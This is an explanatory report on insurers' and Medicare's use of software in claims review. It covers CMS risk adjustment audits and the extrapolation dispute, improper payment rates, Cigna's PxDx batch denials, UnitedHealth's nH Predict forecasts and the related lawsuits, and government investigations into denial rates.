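CMS checks plans' diagnoses through Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audits. It picks a sample of members, asks the plan for medical records that support the diagnoses the plan was paid for, and has coders read them. For years CMS did this on a small scale. CMS (2025) said in May that the agency had last recovered significant overpayments after its audit of 2007 payments. It put overbilling at about $17 billion a year and cited an estimate of up to $43 billion from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

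The same announcement set out a much larger programme.

| | Before May 2025 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Plans audited per year | About 60 | All eligible plans, about 550 |
| Records per plan | 35 | 35 to 200, depending on the plan's size |
| Medical coders | 40 | About 2,000 by September 2025 |

Software would flag diagnoses that the records did not appear to support, and coders would verify those by hand. CMS did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked what kind of technology it would use. The agency says it divides its fraud work similarly, using more than 300 models to screen for unusual billing. A CMS official quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Messick* said in November 2026 that analysts, not AI tools, make the final decisions affecting payments.

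CMS seems not to have expected software to save its coders much work. Under the old system, 40 coders reviewed 35 records from each of 60 plans, or about 52 records per coder. Under the planned system, 2,000 coders would review up to 200 records from each of 550 plans, or at most 55 per coder for each payment year. The backlog complicates the comparison because CMS intended to work through seven payment years at once, which would raise the maximum average to 385 records per coder.

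Checking only the diagnoses that the software flags protects plans from false accusations but misses unsupported diagnoses that the software passes. Which codes the auditors check also matters to plans. Mondaq's *CMS Announces Sweeping Changes to RADV Audits* notes that earlier audits largely gave plans credit for supported diagnoses they had failed to submit, and that newer ones may concentrate on particular codes. An audit confined to suspect codes could favour the government by counting overpayments without giving plans that credit.

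CMS missed its early 2026 target for finishing the audits for 2018 to 2024. According to The Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS's CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026), by late November CMS had begun audits for all of those years except 2022 but had published no findings. It expected to start issuing results for 2018 and 2019 by the end of the year.

The inspector general runs separate audits. In September 2026, audits put overpayments to one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan at almost $180 million over two years (Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*).

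### The dispute over extrapolation

An audit's cost to a plan depends mostly on whether auditors extrapolate, meaning they apply the error found in the sample to everyone in the plan. If auditors examine 200 members and find net overpayments averaging $150 each, the plan owes $30,000 for the sample alone, or $7.5 million if they extrapolate to 50,000 members. Without extrapolation, a plan could treat the audit as a minor expense and would have little financial reason to check its codes beforehand.

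In a 2023 rule, CMS said it would extrapolate for payment years from 2018 onward. It also refused to apply a "fee-for-service adjuster", a deduction that insurers say is needed for fairness. They argue that CMS calculates the weights from traditional Medicare's data, which also contain wrong diagnoses. Suppose ten patients in those data have a diabetes code, but only eight have diabetes, and each of those eight costs an extra $3,000. The average extra cost per coded patient is $2,400. If a plan may keep payment only for verified diabetics, it receives $2,400 for each, although each costs an extra $3,000. CMS answers that a plan must return money it received for a diagnosis the medical record does not support, even if traditional Medicare's data contain errors.

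Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down on procedural grounds. CMS had first defended dropping the adjuster with a statistical study but later relied mainly on a legal argument, and the judge held that the public had not had a fair chance to comment on that argument. Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* quotes his finding that insurers had relied on the agency's earlier position and could face "enormous unforeseen costs". He did not decide whether plans are entitled to the adjuster.

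The government appealed. Its *Defendants Opening Brief* (2026) argues that the final rule met the legal notice requirement because it was a logical outgrowth of the proposal. *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA* (Brewer, 2026) reports that the appeal judges appeared doubtful at a hearing on 5 October 2026. One question was whether letting an agency change its rationale "upends" the rulemaking process.

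On 16 November, before the appeal was decided, CMS proposed extrapolation again, from 2018 onward and without the adjuster. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to "CRUSH" Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026) describes the proposal as essentially the same as the vacated provisions. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. At the end of November 2026, CMS could still audit plans' diagnoses, but its power to extrapolate from the results depended on the undecided appeal and the unfinished rule.

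Expected recoveries have also grown. The government had expected the 2023 rule to recover about $4.7 billion over ten years, according to Healthcare Dive. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports that the agency expects the new one to recover about $9 billion per payment year. Much of the difference probably comes from auditing every eligible plan, but both figures are forecasts by the government, which would collect the money.

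### How much Medicare pays in error

CMS also estimates each year how much Medicare pays improperly. For traditional Medicare, reviewers check a random sample of claims against the rules on coverage, coding and payment. For Medicare Advantage, they check whether records support the diagnoses behind the payments. An improper payment may be an overpayment, an underpayment or one that nobody can verify. CMS warns in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) that the total does not measure fraud.

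| Programme | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare | 6.55%, $28.8 billion | 7.32%, $34.0 billion |
| Medicare Advantage | 6.09%, $23.7 billion | 5.7%, $23.9 billion |

The 2026 figures, from Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026) and KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity*, are not rates of wrong coding. In traditional Medicare, a missing signature can make the payment for an otherwise appropriate claim improper. AAPC, which certifies coders, reported that incorrect coding accounted for 11.6 percent of traditional Medicare's improper payments in the 2023 figures. If that share still held in fiscal 2026, wrong codes would account for about $3.9 billion, or less than 1 percent of payments. The most common coding error in doctors' bills was charging for too high a level of visit, followed by charging for too low a level.

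In Medicare Advantage, wrong diagnoses seem to matter more. CMS's *Part C Improper Payment Measure (Part C IPM)* attributes only 0.22 percentage points of the 6.09 percent improper payment rate for fiscal 2025 to missing or insufficient documentation. However, Becker's *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B* reports that CMS attributed the errors mainly to insufficient documentation to support diagnoses. The most likely explanation is that the 0.22 points cover records that plans failed to produce or that reviewers could not use. In most of the remaining cases, reviewers presumably had a record and found that it did not match the diagnosis Medicare had paid for.

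The errors also mostly favour the plans. CMS puts overpayments and underpayments at $23.67 billion combined, and overpayments net of underpayments at $19.20 billion. That implies about $21.4 billion in overpayments and $2.2 billion in underpayments. Random mistakes would not normally favour plans by nearly ten to one, but the imbalance could come from searching records only for codes that raise payment as easily as from deliberate false coding.

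### AI-written notes and higher bills

These rates cannot show whether AI note-taking has raised the levels that doctors bill. The traditional Medicare figure for fiscal 2026 covers claims from July 2024 to June 2025, and the Medicare Advantage figure for fiscal 2025 covers payments made in 2023, when far fewer doctors used the tools. More fundamentally, reviewers compare the bill with the note. If software writes a fuller note and the doctor bills a higher level to match, they will count the payment as proper, so AI scribes could lower the improper payment rate while Medicare's spending rises.

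The billing level of an office visit depends on the difficulty of the medical decisions or the time the doctor spent. An AI scribe can legitimately justify a higher level by recording a medication change the doctor would have forgotten to write down. But if it records a passing mention of kidney disease as a problem the doctor assessed, the note can falsely justify the same level.

Coding software also responds to instructions about how aggressively to bill. Shing and colleagues described coding style using several scales, one of which runs from the lowest defensible visit level to the highest supportable one. When they set every scale to its maximum, the model's agreement with the procedure codes on file fell from 60 to 6 on one set of notes and from 60 to 35 on the other. The test changed several coding habits at once and did not measure payment, but given this result, an auditor should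 ask to see the software's instructions as well as its codes.

To find out whether scribes inflate bills, researchers would need to compare how doctors' billing changed after they adopted scribes with how it changed over the same period for similar doctors who did not. They would then need to check a sample of notes against recordings of the visits.

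## Cigna's PxDx system: physicians who signed denials in batches

Private insurers also check diagnosis codes, and a mismatch can leave the patient with the bill. In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 charge, calling the test "not medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a physician employed to review claims, had signed the denial letter. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum that she had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

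### From mismatch to signature

Cigna called the system PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010, built it with his team. It used a list of tests and procedures, each matched with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When a provider billed for a listed test, software compared the diagnosis on the claim with the list. If they matched, Cigna paid automatically. If they didn't, the claim went into a batch of proposed denials, which a medical director signed electronically. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials without seeing patients' records, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

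Batch signing in PxDx made it cheap for Cigna to deny small claims that it had previously paid rather than review. Former executives said an ordinary medical denial, which involved a nurse's screening and a medical director's decision, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to PxDx. It was then paying for the test in every case. In a presentation, Cigna estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and it went on to add the test.

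One former executive said that colleagues had worried the system might fall into a legal grey zone, but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

### What 1.2 seconds allows

Cigna's physicians denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that ProPublica reviewed. That comes to about 100 hours of physicians' time. At five minutes each, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 70 physicians for two months.

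| Time per case | 300,000 denials | 60,000 denials | What a physician could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 20 hours | Almost nothing about the individual claim |
| 10 seconds | 833 hours | 167 hours | Whether the two codes match a policy the physician already knows |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 5,000 hours | The policy, earlier claims and a short visit note, but not a long hospital chart |

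Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. An average also doesn't show how the time was distributed, since a doctor who spent ten minutes on one claim in 500 and none on the rest would average 1.2 seconds too. But the number of denials per doctor also suggests that doctors spent little time per claim, and it doesn't depend on timing data. The physician who signed van Terheyden's letter rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had worked 40 hours a week on nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each.

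In ten seconds, a physician can do little more than repeat the comparison the software has already made, and she will nearly always get the same answer. To catch a wrong denial, she needs information the software did not use, such as the patient's symptoms or an earlier test result. Five minutes may be enough to find this in a simple case if she has the patient's chart. Claims usually arrive without the chart, so the insurer would often have to request it.

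The time spent on a case limits how much a reviewer can have read. An insurer can calculate the average time per case by dividing hours worked by decisions signed. Cigna already had the case counts, because it sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had handled. A log of whether the reviewer opened the record would be better evidence.

Five-minute reviews could have cost less than they saved. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, a 1.2-second review costs five cents and a five-minute review costs $12.50. Reviewing all 17,800 nerve-test denials for five minutes each would have cost about $222,500 a year, less than a tenth of the expected saving. This estimate excludes the cost of obtaining records and paying the claims reviewers would have approved.

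### Cigna's defence

Cigna publicly describes PxDx as a tool for paying doctors faster. The company says it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening, that it covers only for particular diagnoses. It accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes for vitamin D tests. Cigna says it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1 percent of all its claims.

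Cigna argues that the review does not deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. A provider can appeal or resubmit the claim with an updated code, and a provider in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for what Cigna refuses to pay. Cigna says that the savings go to employers and other clients, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

Cigna also disputes how critics describe the technology. Cigna (2023) called it software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and Cigna (2025) again denied in a court filing that PxDx is an algorithm. A fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but ProPublica's account does not suggest that PxDx used machine learning.

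Cigna (2024) told a California court that lawsuits over PxDx rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how the process works and when the company uses it. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing that sets out both sides' positions in one lawsuit, Cigna said its medical directors review the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information from the claim. The company said they approve the denial only if they agree with it.

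This defence is partly right. If the 300,000 denials were the 6 percent of claims that Cigna did not pay automatically, it paid about 4.7 million others in the same two months. That figure doesn't show how carefully anyone examined the 300,000. The point about savings is right where an employer pays its workers' claims itself, but the plaintiffs allege in the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that Cigna funded five of their six plans. They also allege that PxDx denied coverage for one man's epidural injections for neck pain, the first two rounds of which cost about $5,000.

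Appeals were a weak safeguard. Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx denial, which would be 15,000 of the 300,000 denials. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test.

### Whether a code mismatch needs a physician

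Software can detect without a doctor's help that a diagnosis code is missing from a list, but working out why is harder. The clinic may have chosen a vague or mistaken code, which its billing staff can correct. If the code is right, someone has to judge whether the patient had a good reason for the test even though the diagnosis isn't on the list.

Cigna says it based PxDx largely on Medicare's practice, and that Medicare denies mismatched claims administratively, without offering the treating doctor a conversation with a physician. ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system stops wrongly coded claims but does not reject them on medical grounds. Cigna's account is more accurate on this point, because for many laboratory tests Medicare's contractors publish lists of accepted diagnoses, automatically deny claims with other codes, and treat those denials as findings that the test was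 not medically necessary. Having a physician sign every mismatch denial is therefore not universal practice, and a signature without review adds little except the impression that a physician made the decision.

An insurer could instead return a mismatched claim and explain that it does not accept the code for that test. The provider could correct the code or defend it, and a physician would review only the defended claims. If providers defended one in ten, 300,000 mismatches would produce 30,000 reviews, or 2,500 hours of work at five minutes each. Physicians would still have to write the list and keep it current, because one mistake in it causes a wrong denial every time the same situation comes up.

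Under this arrangement, as under PxDx, telling a clinic that another code will get the claim paid tempts it to use that code whether or not it fits the patient. The insurer would therefore need to check a sample of the resubmitted claims against the medical records.

Federal rules for employers' health plans leave room for such a system. They require the plan to consult a health professional when an appeal depends on medical judgment, but not before the first denial. Some states do require this before the first denial, and an insurer must have a physician decide if its own policy promises that.

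### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and five other members of employer plans centred their lawsuit against Cigna on that promise. Their complaint quotes Cigna's policies as stating that medical necessity is determined "by a Medical Director". They sued mainly under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employers' benefit plans, which requires those who run a plan to follow its terms. Cigna replied that it had kept the promise because, by the plaintiffs' own account, doctors used the system to issue the denials.

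Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in March 2025, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Even assuming the plan gave Cigna wide discretion to interpret its terms, he held that a plan promising a medical director's decision does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

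At that stage a judge must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations, including the 1.2-second figure. The ruling is strong authority on what the plan wording means, but Drozd made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked.

| Claim | Result in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Payment of the denied benefits, under ERISA | Dismissed for all six plaintiffs, who had not identified plan terms covering their treatment |
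| Breach of Cigna's duty to follow the plan, under ERISA | Continued for Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas |
| Unfair competition, under California law | Continued for Dababneh and Abbas; Rentsch had sued too late |

Kisting-Leung and two others lacked standing for the second and third claims because they could not show that PxDx had denied their bills. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter and that Cigna's files held no such letter for these three. The plaintiffs produced no contrary evidence. Cigna was therefore right that some critics had misunderstood when it used PxDx. The episode also shows how hard it can be for patients to find out how an insurer decided their claims.

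The California claim relied on a statute that allows only a physician or another competent licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. ERISA overrides many state laws that affect employer plans, but not those that regulate insurance. Drozd held that the statute regulates insurance, partly because it stops insurers from selling a cheaper policy under which someone or something other than a clinician makes the decision.

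The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint, so the claim for unpaid benefits stayed out of the case. Drozd confirmed that they could seek an order changing how Cigna handles claims. They also want Cigna to give up money it gained through PxDx, but he did not decide whether ERISA allows that.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and only Dababneh and Rentsch were still listed as plaintiffs in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In it, the parties asked the judge to postpone several deadlines by a few weeks so they could question one more Cigna representative.

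Under the proposed schedule, the plaintiffs' request to represent a class of Cigna members was due on 29 October 2026, and the last brief on it is due on 15 March 2027. Most other motions are due by 17 May 2027. The stipulation does not move the trial, which an earlier order set for 30 November 2027.

Cigna opposes a class action, arguing that the reasons for denial vary by service and by claim. That objection is fair if the court has to decide whether each test was necessary, but it carries less weight if the question is whether a physician decided at all, since the plaintiffs say Cigna handled every PxDx denial the same way.

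A parallel case in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, also challenges PxDx under ERISA and state unfair competition law. The plaintiffs in both cases are sharing evidence, and each of Cigna's witnesses will testify only once before trial, covering both cases.

### The Labor Department's bulk-denial case

The bulk-denial case that KFF describes involved UMR, a claims administrator that UnitedHealth owns. The Department of Labor, which enforces ERISA, sued UMR in 2023, alleging that it had denied claims for urine drug screens without deciding whether each patient needed the test, and had rejected emergency-room claims based on diagnosis codes.

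The department did not have to overcome the core of Cigna's defence, that a physician signed every denial. It could also sue over all the affected plans without finding individual patients who held the right letter or persuading a judge to certify a class. Its settlement with UMR compensated patients, which the Kisting-Leung plaintiffs can no longer achieve through a claim for unpaid benefits. But because UMR settled, no court ruled on how much individual review ERISA requires.

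## UnitedHealth's nH Predict: a forecast that reviewers were expected to follow

UnitedHealth, which owns UMR, is also defending a lawsuit over how it decides when to stop paying for older patients' rehabilitation. Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man with a Medicare Advantage plan, fractured a leg and ankle in 2022. His estate alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after about 19 days, relying on nH Predict, a program that forecasts how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth says physicians make these decisions under Medicare's rules and that it does not use the forecast to deny care.

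### What nH Predict produces

Post-acute care is the nursing and rehabilitation that patients receive after a hospital stay. naviHealth began managing it for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the company the next year. When a patient enters a skilled nursing facility, naviHealth's nH Predict uses data on similar past patients to estimate how long she will stay. It also estimates how much therapy she will need, how much function she may regain, how likely she is to return to hospital and how much help she will need afterwards.

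Medicare can cover up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility, but only while the patient needs skilled care every day and can't practically get it elsewhere, so someone has to keep deciding whether the patient still qualifies.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which came with sworn declarations from naviHealth managers, describes the review process. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the forecast to plan the patient's discharge and help choose the date of the next coverage review. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators can't deny care themselves. If the medical director ends coverage, the facility gives the patient a notice, normally at least two days before payment stops, but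 the patient receives a detailed explanation only after appealing.

About 1,500 coordinators handle continuing stays, and another 460 clinicians handle prior authorization. Physicians working the equivalent of about 122 full-time jobs make the denials for both groups.

Even on UnitedHealth's account, the forecast can affect when payment stops, because it influences when someone next reviews the patient's coverage. Suppose each review of a patient who still qualifies has a 5 percent chance of wrongly ending her coverage. Over four reviews, her chance of wrongly losing coverage is about 19 percent. If forecasts that are too short lead coordinators to review patients earlier and more often, more patients will lose coverage by mistake, even if no physician sees the forecasts.

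The forecast is also based on similar patients, while Medicare asks what the individual patient needs. If 17 days is the median stay for similar patients, half of them stayed at least that long. The number is useful for booking a home nurse, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular woman can climb her stairs on day 17.

Until May 2023, naviHealth also ran nH Predict reports during prior authorization. When a clinician could not approve a request for admission to a skilled nursing facility, naviHealth's procedure was to run a report as the case went to a medical director. UnitedHealth's lawyers state that medical directors never relied on the program to deny these requests. They cite a declaration by Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, who swears that naviHealth "does not use" nH Predict to deny care and that it stopped running the prior authorization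 reports in 2023. She does not swear that no physician relied on a report before then.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The estates of Lokken and another patient, Dale Tetzloff, sued in November 2023, and other patients or their families later joined. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty to carry out a contract in good faith.

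Both surviving claims depend on the document that sets out each member's coverage. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) argues that UnitedHealth broke the document's promise to have appropriate medical professionals make individual decisions. UnitedHealth quotes the wording as "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care. Tunheim later confirmed that the contract claims are limited to breaches of this document.

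The court will therefore ask who decided to stop paying for Lokken's care. It does not have to decide whether he needed a twentieth day of it. The surviving dispute over Cigna's PxDx is similar, but these plaintiffs may find their case harder to prove. They have no figure like Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial, and UnitedHealth's promise mentions clinical staff as well as physicians. They will need evidence that the forecast replaced the clinicians' judgment.

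| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What UnitedHealth answers |
|---|---|---|
| What ends coverage? | The forecast, which UnitedHealth presents as a recommendation but staff must follow | A physician's decision under Medicare's criteria |
| What happens to staff who depart from the forecast? | UnitedHealth disciplines or dismisses them | It denies this |
| How often is nH Predict wrong? | 90 percent of the time, and UnitedHealth knows it | It denies this |

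No court has decided any of these questions. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken had physical therapy in early July 2022, that someone appealed for him, and that it did not cover the services he received after the denial. It does not admit that the forecast played any part in the denial.

The plaintiffs describe ten stays that UnitedHealth stopped covering after roughly 8 to 19 days, and they see the similarity as a sign that the program influenced the decisions. This is weak evidence, because short stays are common in rehabilitation and the lawyers chose which patients to include. A better test would take a random sample of patients and compare the forecast with the date coverage ended and the patient's condition on that date. If coverage often ended on the forecast day for patients whose records showed a setback,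 it would be hard to believe that clinicians were deciding independently. UnitedHealth says it offered records for a random sample and that the plaintiffs never responded.

UnitedHealth wanted the court to decide first whether nH Predict replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. Her next major ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), came on 9 March 2026 and granted at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in each of seven categories.

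Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how naviHealth developed nH Predict and whether it designed the program to replace physicians' decisions. The company also had to produce its policies for nursing-facility claims back to January 2017, so that the plaintiffs could compare its practices before and after it adopted nH Predict. The order also covers the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, the savings the company expected on post-acute claims when it bought naviHealth, and the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 potential class members.

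UnitedHealth did not have to produce the program's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. The plaintiffs may therefore learn much more about how staff used the forecasts than about why a forecast was wrong. Elkins also postponed the central question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

The rulings since then have not answered that question. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that no witness had given a deposition about the facts by August. According to UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs had also raised a new theory of damages in April, which was that misstatements in the company's bids to Medicare had made payment rates artificially high. UnitedHealth asked to add the defence that private lawsuits cannot challenge rates a regulator has approved. A minute entry from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) records that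 Elkins allowed this on 1 September, but she did not rule on whether the defence was sound.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Elkins has since postponed an earlier deadline by a month and asked the parties to propose changes to others.

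### The Senate investigation

The largest body of evidence on these denials comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff used more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, according to RISE's *Medicare Advantage prior authorization investigation*. The three insurers cover about 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members.

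UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute prior authorization requests rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 10.9 percent in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities alone rose about ninefold over the same period. In 2022 UnitedHealthcare and CVS each denied post-acute requests at about three times their overall rate, and Humana at more than 16 times its overall rate. Senate staff concluded that the insurers were deliberately targeting an expensive kind of care. Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) notes that UnitedHealthcare's rate climbed as it was introducing automated processes, and that the staff also accused CVS of using AI to cut costs.

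Elkins relied on the UnitedHealthcare figures when she ordered the company to produce documents from before July 2019. The figures show that its decisions changed sharply, but they don't isolate the effect of nH Predict. naviHealth took over the reviews when the forecasts were introduced, so new staff or a stricter reading of Medicare's rules could account for some of the increase. The post-acute figures include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth swears it does not use nH Predict. They also count requests for admission, while nH Predict is mainly used during a stay.

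A denial rate also doesn't show how many denials were wrong. UnitedHealthcare may have refused more people who qualified, or in 2019 it may have approved too many who didn't, and only an audit of sampled cases could show which.

The Senate staff also described a proposed machine-learning tool for flagging the denials that patients were likely to appeal. An insurer could use such a tool to correct doubtful denials early, or to concentrate careful review on the patients most likely to appeal, which would lower its overturn rate without helping those who don't.

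### Why a 90 percent overturn rate is not a 90 percent error rate

The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate and that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal denied claims. Healthcare Dive explains that the 90 percent is the alleged share of appealed denials that patients got overturned. UnitedHealth disputes that figure.

Even if both numbers are right, they provide almost no information about denials that patients didn't appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. Nobody would have re-examined the remaining 99,800, so even if every appeal was decided correctly, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 180 to 99,980.

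We can't safely assume that a particular insurer's appealed denials are wrong more often than its other denials, or guess the size of any difference. Patients may appeal mainly the strongest cases, as in the earlier example of the nurse's denials, but some people with excellent cases never appeal because they have dementia, have no relative nearby, or go home rather than risk a bill of several hundred dollars a day.

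The alleged appeal rate may not describe Medicare Advantage. It is close to KFF's published figure for a different market, the individual plans sold through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces. Medicare Advantage members and their doctors contest denials much more often. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage plans denied about 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent of nearly 53 million. Patients or providers appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and plans fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

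| Outcome of the 4.1 million denials | Approximate number | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 380,000 | 9.3% |
| Appealed and upheld | 91,000 | 2.2% |
| Never appealed | 3.63 million | 88.5% |

With an overturn rate above 80 percent, the share of all denials that were wrong could still be anywhere from 9.3 to 97.8 percent. The low figure applies if only the reversed denials were wrong, and the high figure if every denial that nobody appealed was wrong too.

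The lower figure isn't a true minimum either. A plan may reverse a denial because the doctor sent a missing test result, and the denial could have been reasonable without that result. The patient still waited for care she should have had, but the cause may have been poor record-sharing rather than bad judgment. Appeals also sometimes uphold wrong denials.

KFF's range covers requests of every kind to every Medicare Advantage insurer, so it doesn't measure nH Predict. Patients whose nursing coverage is ending also use a separate fast appeal to an outside reviewer. The *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* cites a similar overturn rate, more than 80 percent, against UnitedHealth. In its answer, the company objects that the allegation appears to draw on market-wide data, and denies that the figure is true of its own denials.

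### What the inspector general found in a random sample

The Health and Human Services inspector general reviewed a random sample of denials, so its results did not depend on who appealed. For a 2022 report, its reviewers examined 250 prior authorization requests that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in the first week of June 2019. They found that 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules. With a sample of that size, the true figure was probably between about 9 and 17 percent.

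The wrongly denied requests included advanced imaging and stays in post-acute facilities. Insurers commonly denied requests for not meeting requirements that Medicare's rules did not contain, such as an X-ray before a more advanced scan. They also commonly denied requests for missing documents, even though the patient's file already supported the request.

If the 13 percent rate also held for the 4.1 million denials in 2024, about 530,000 of them were wrong. That rate is near the bottom of the range from KFF's figures and far below 90 percent, but the errors would still have affected many patients, most of them old or disabled.

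Comparing the two sources suggests that many reversals did not correct plain errors. If all 380,000 had, patients or their doctors would have appealed about 70 percent of the wrong denials and fewer than 3 percent of the right ones. Few people can judge Medicare's rules that accurately. More likely, many successful appeals supplied new evidence, or plans gave way on cases they could have defended.

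Neither the 13 percent figure nor KFF's range measures nH Predict. The inspector general's cases came from June 2019, the month before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth. The inspector general has since issued reports specifically on post-acute denials. Those reports prompted two senators to demand records from UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

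### What a target does to an independent reviewer

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing-facility stays within 1 percent of the days nH Predict forecast, FindLaw reports. For a 17-day forecast, 1 percent is about four hours, so if the target applied to each patient, staff could meet it only by matching the forecast. If it applied to a coordinator's average, a coordinator with 40 such patients could exceed their combined forecast of 680 days by fewer than seven. If one patient needed ten extra days, at least one other would have to leave earlier than forecast to keep the average within the target.

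UnitedHealth argued that it should not have to disclose how it evaluates coordinators, because only medical directors can deny care. Elkins ordered it to produce the evaluation records for both groups. She was right to include the coordinators, because they choose which cases a physician sees.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, all still qualify for care on their review date. Without a target, coordinators approve 900 and refer 100 to physicians, who wrongly end coverage for 10 percent of them, or 10 patients. If coordinators worry about exceeding the forecast and refer 400 instead, physicians with the same error rate wrongly end coverage for 40. An investigator who questioned only the physicians could miss the forecast's effect, because they could truthfully say they had never looked at one.

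UnitedHealth has agreed to produce documents to show that it does not pay medical directors according to how many requests they approve or deny. If that is true, it removes one obvious incentive at the last step of review. But a coordinator with full authority on paper to approve another week of care may still expect a reprimand for doing so. By Imsirovic's test, that coordinator lacks the authority to challenge the software. The claim that UnitedHealth's coordinators were in this position is still only an allegation, and the performance and disciplinary records that Elkins ordered should be the best evidence on it.

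Pressure to follow the forecasts also distorts the evidence an insurer would need to judge its software. Automation bias can already lower the override rate, and if an employer also penalizes disagreement, a low rate may mean only that staff have learned what is expected of them. The forecasts will also look accurate, because staff have helped make the stays match them. If the developer then trains the next version on those stays, that version will predict when UnitedHealth stops paying, which may be well before the patient is ready to go home.

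## State laws that require a clinician to decide denials

The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth rely mostly on promises in their plan documents. A growing number of states impose a similar duty by statute. Most of these laws allow software to help but require a clinician to make any denial for lack of medical necessity. They differ on what the clinician must do before denying care, and the most weakly worded ones may permit something close to what Cigna's doctors allegedly did.

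### California's SB 1120

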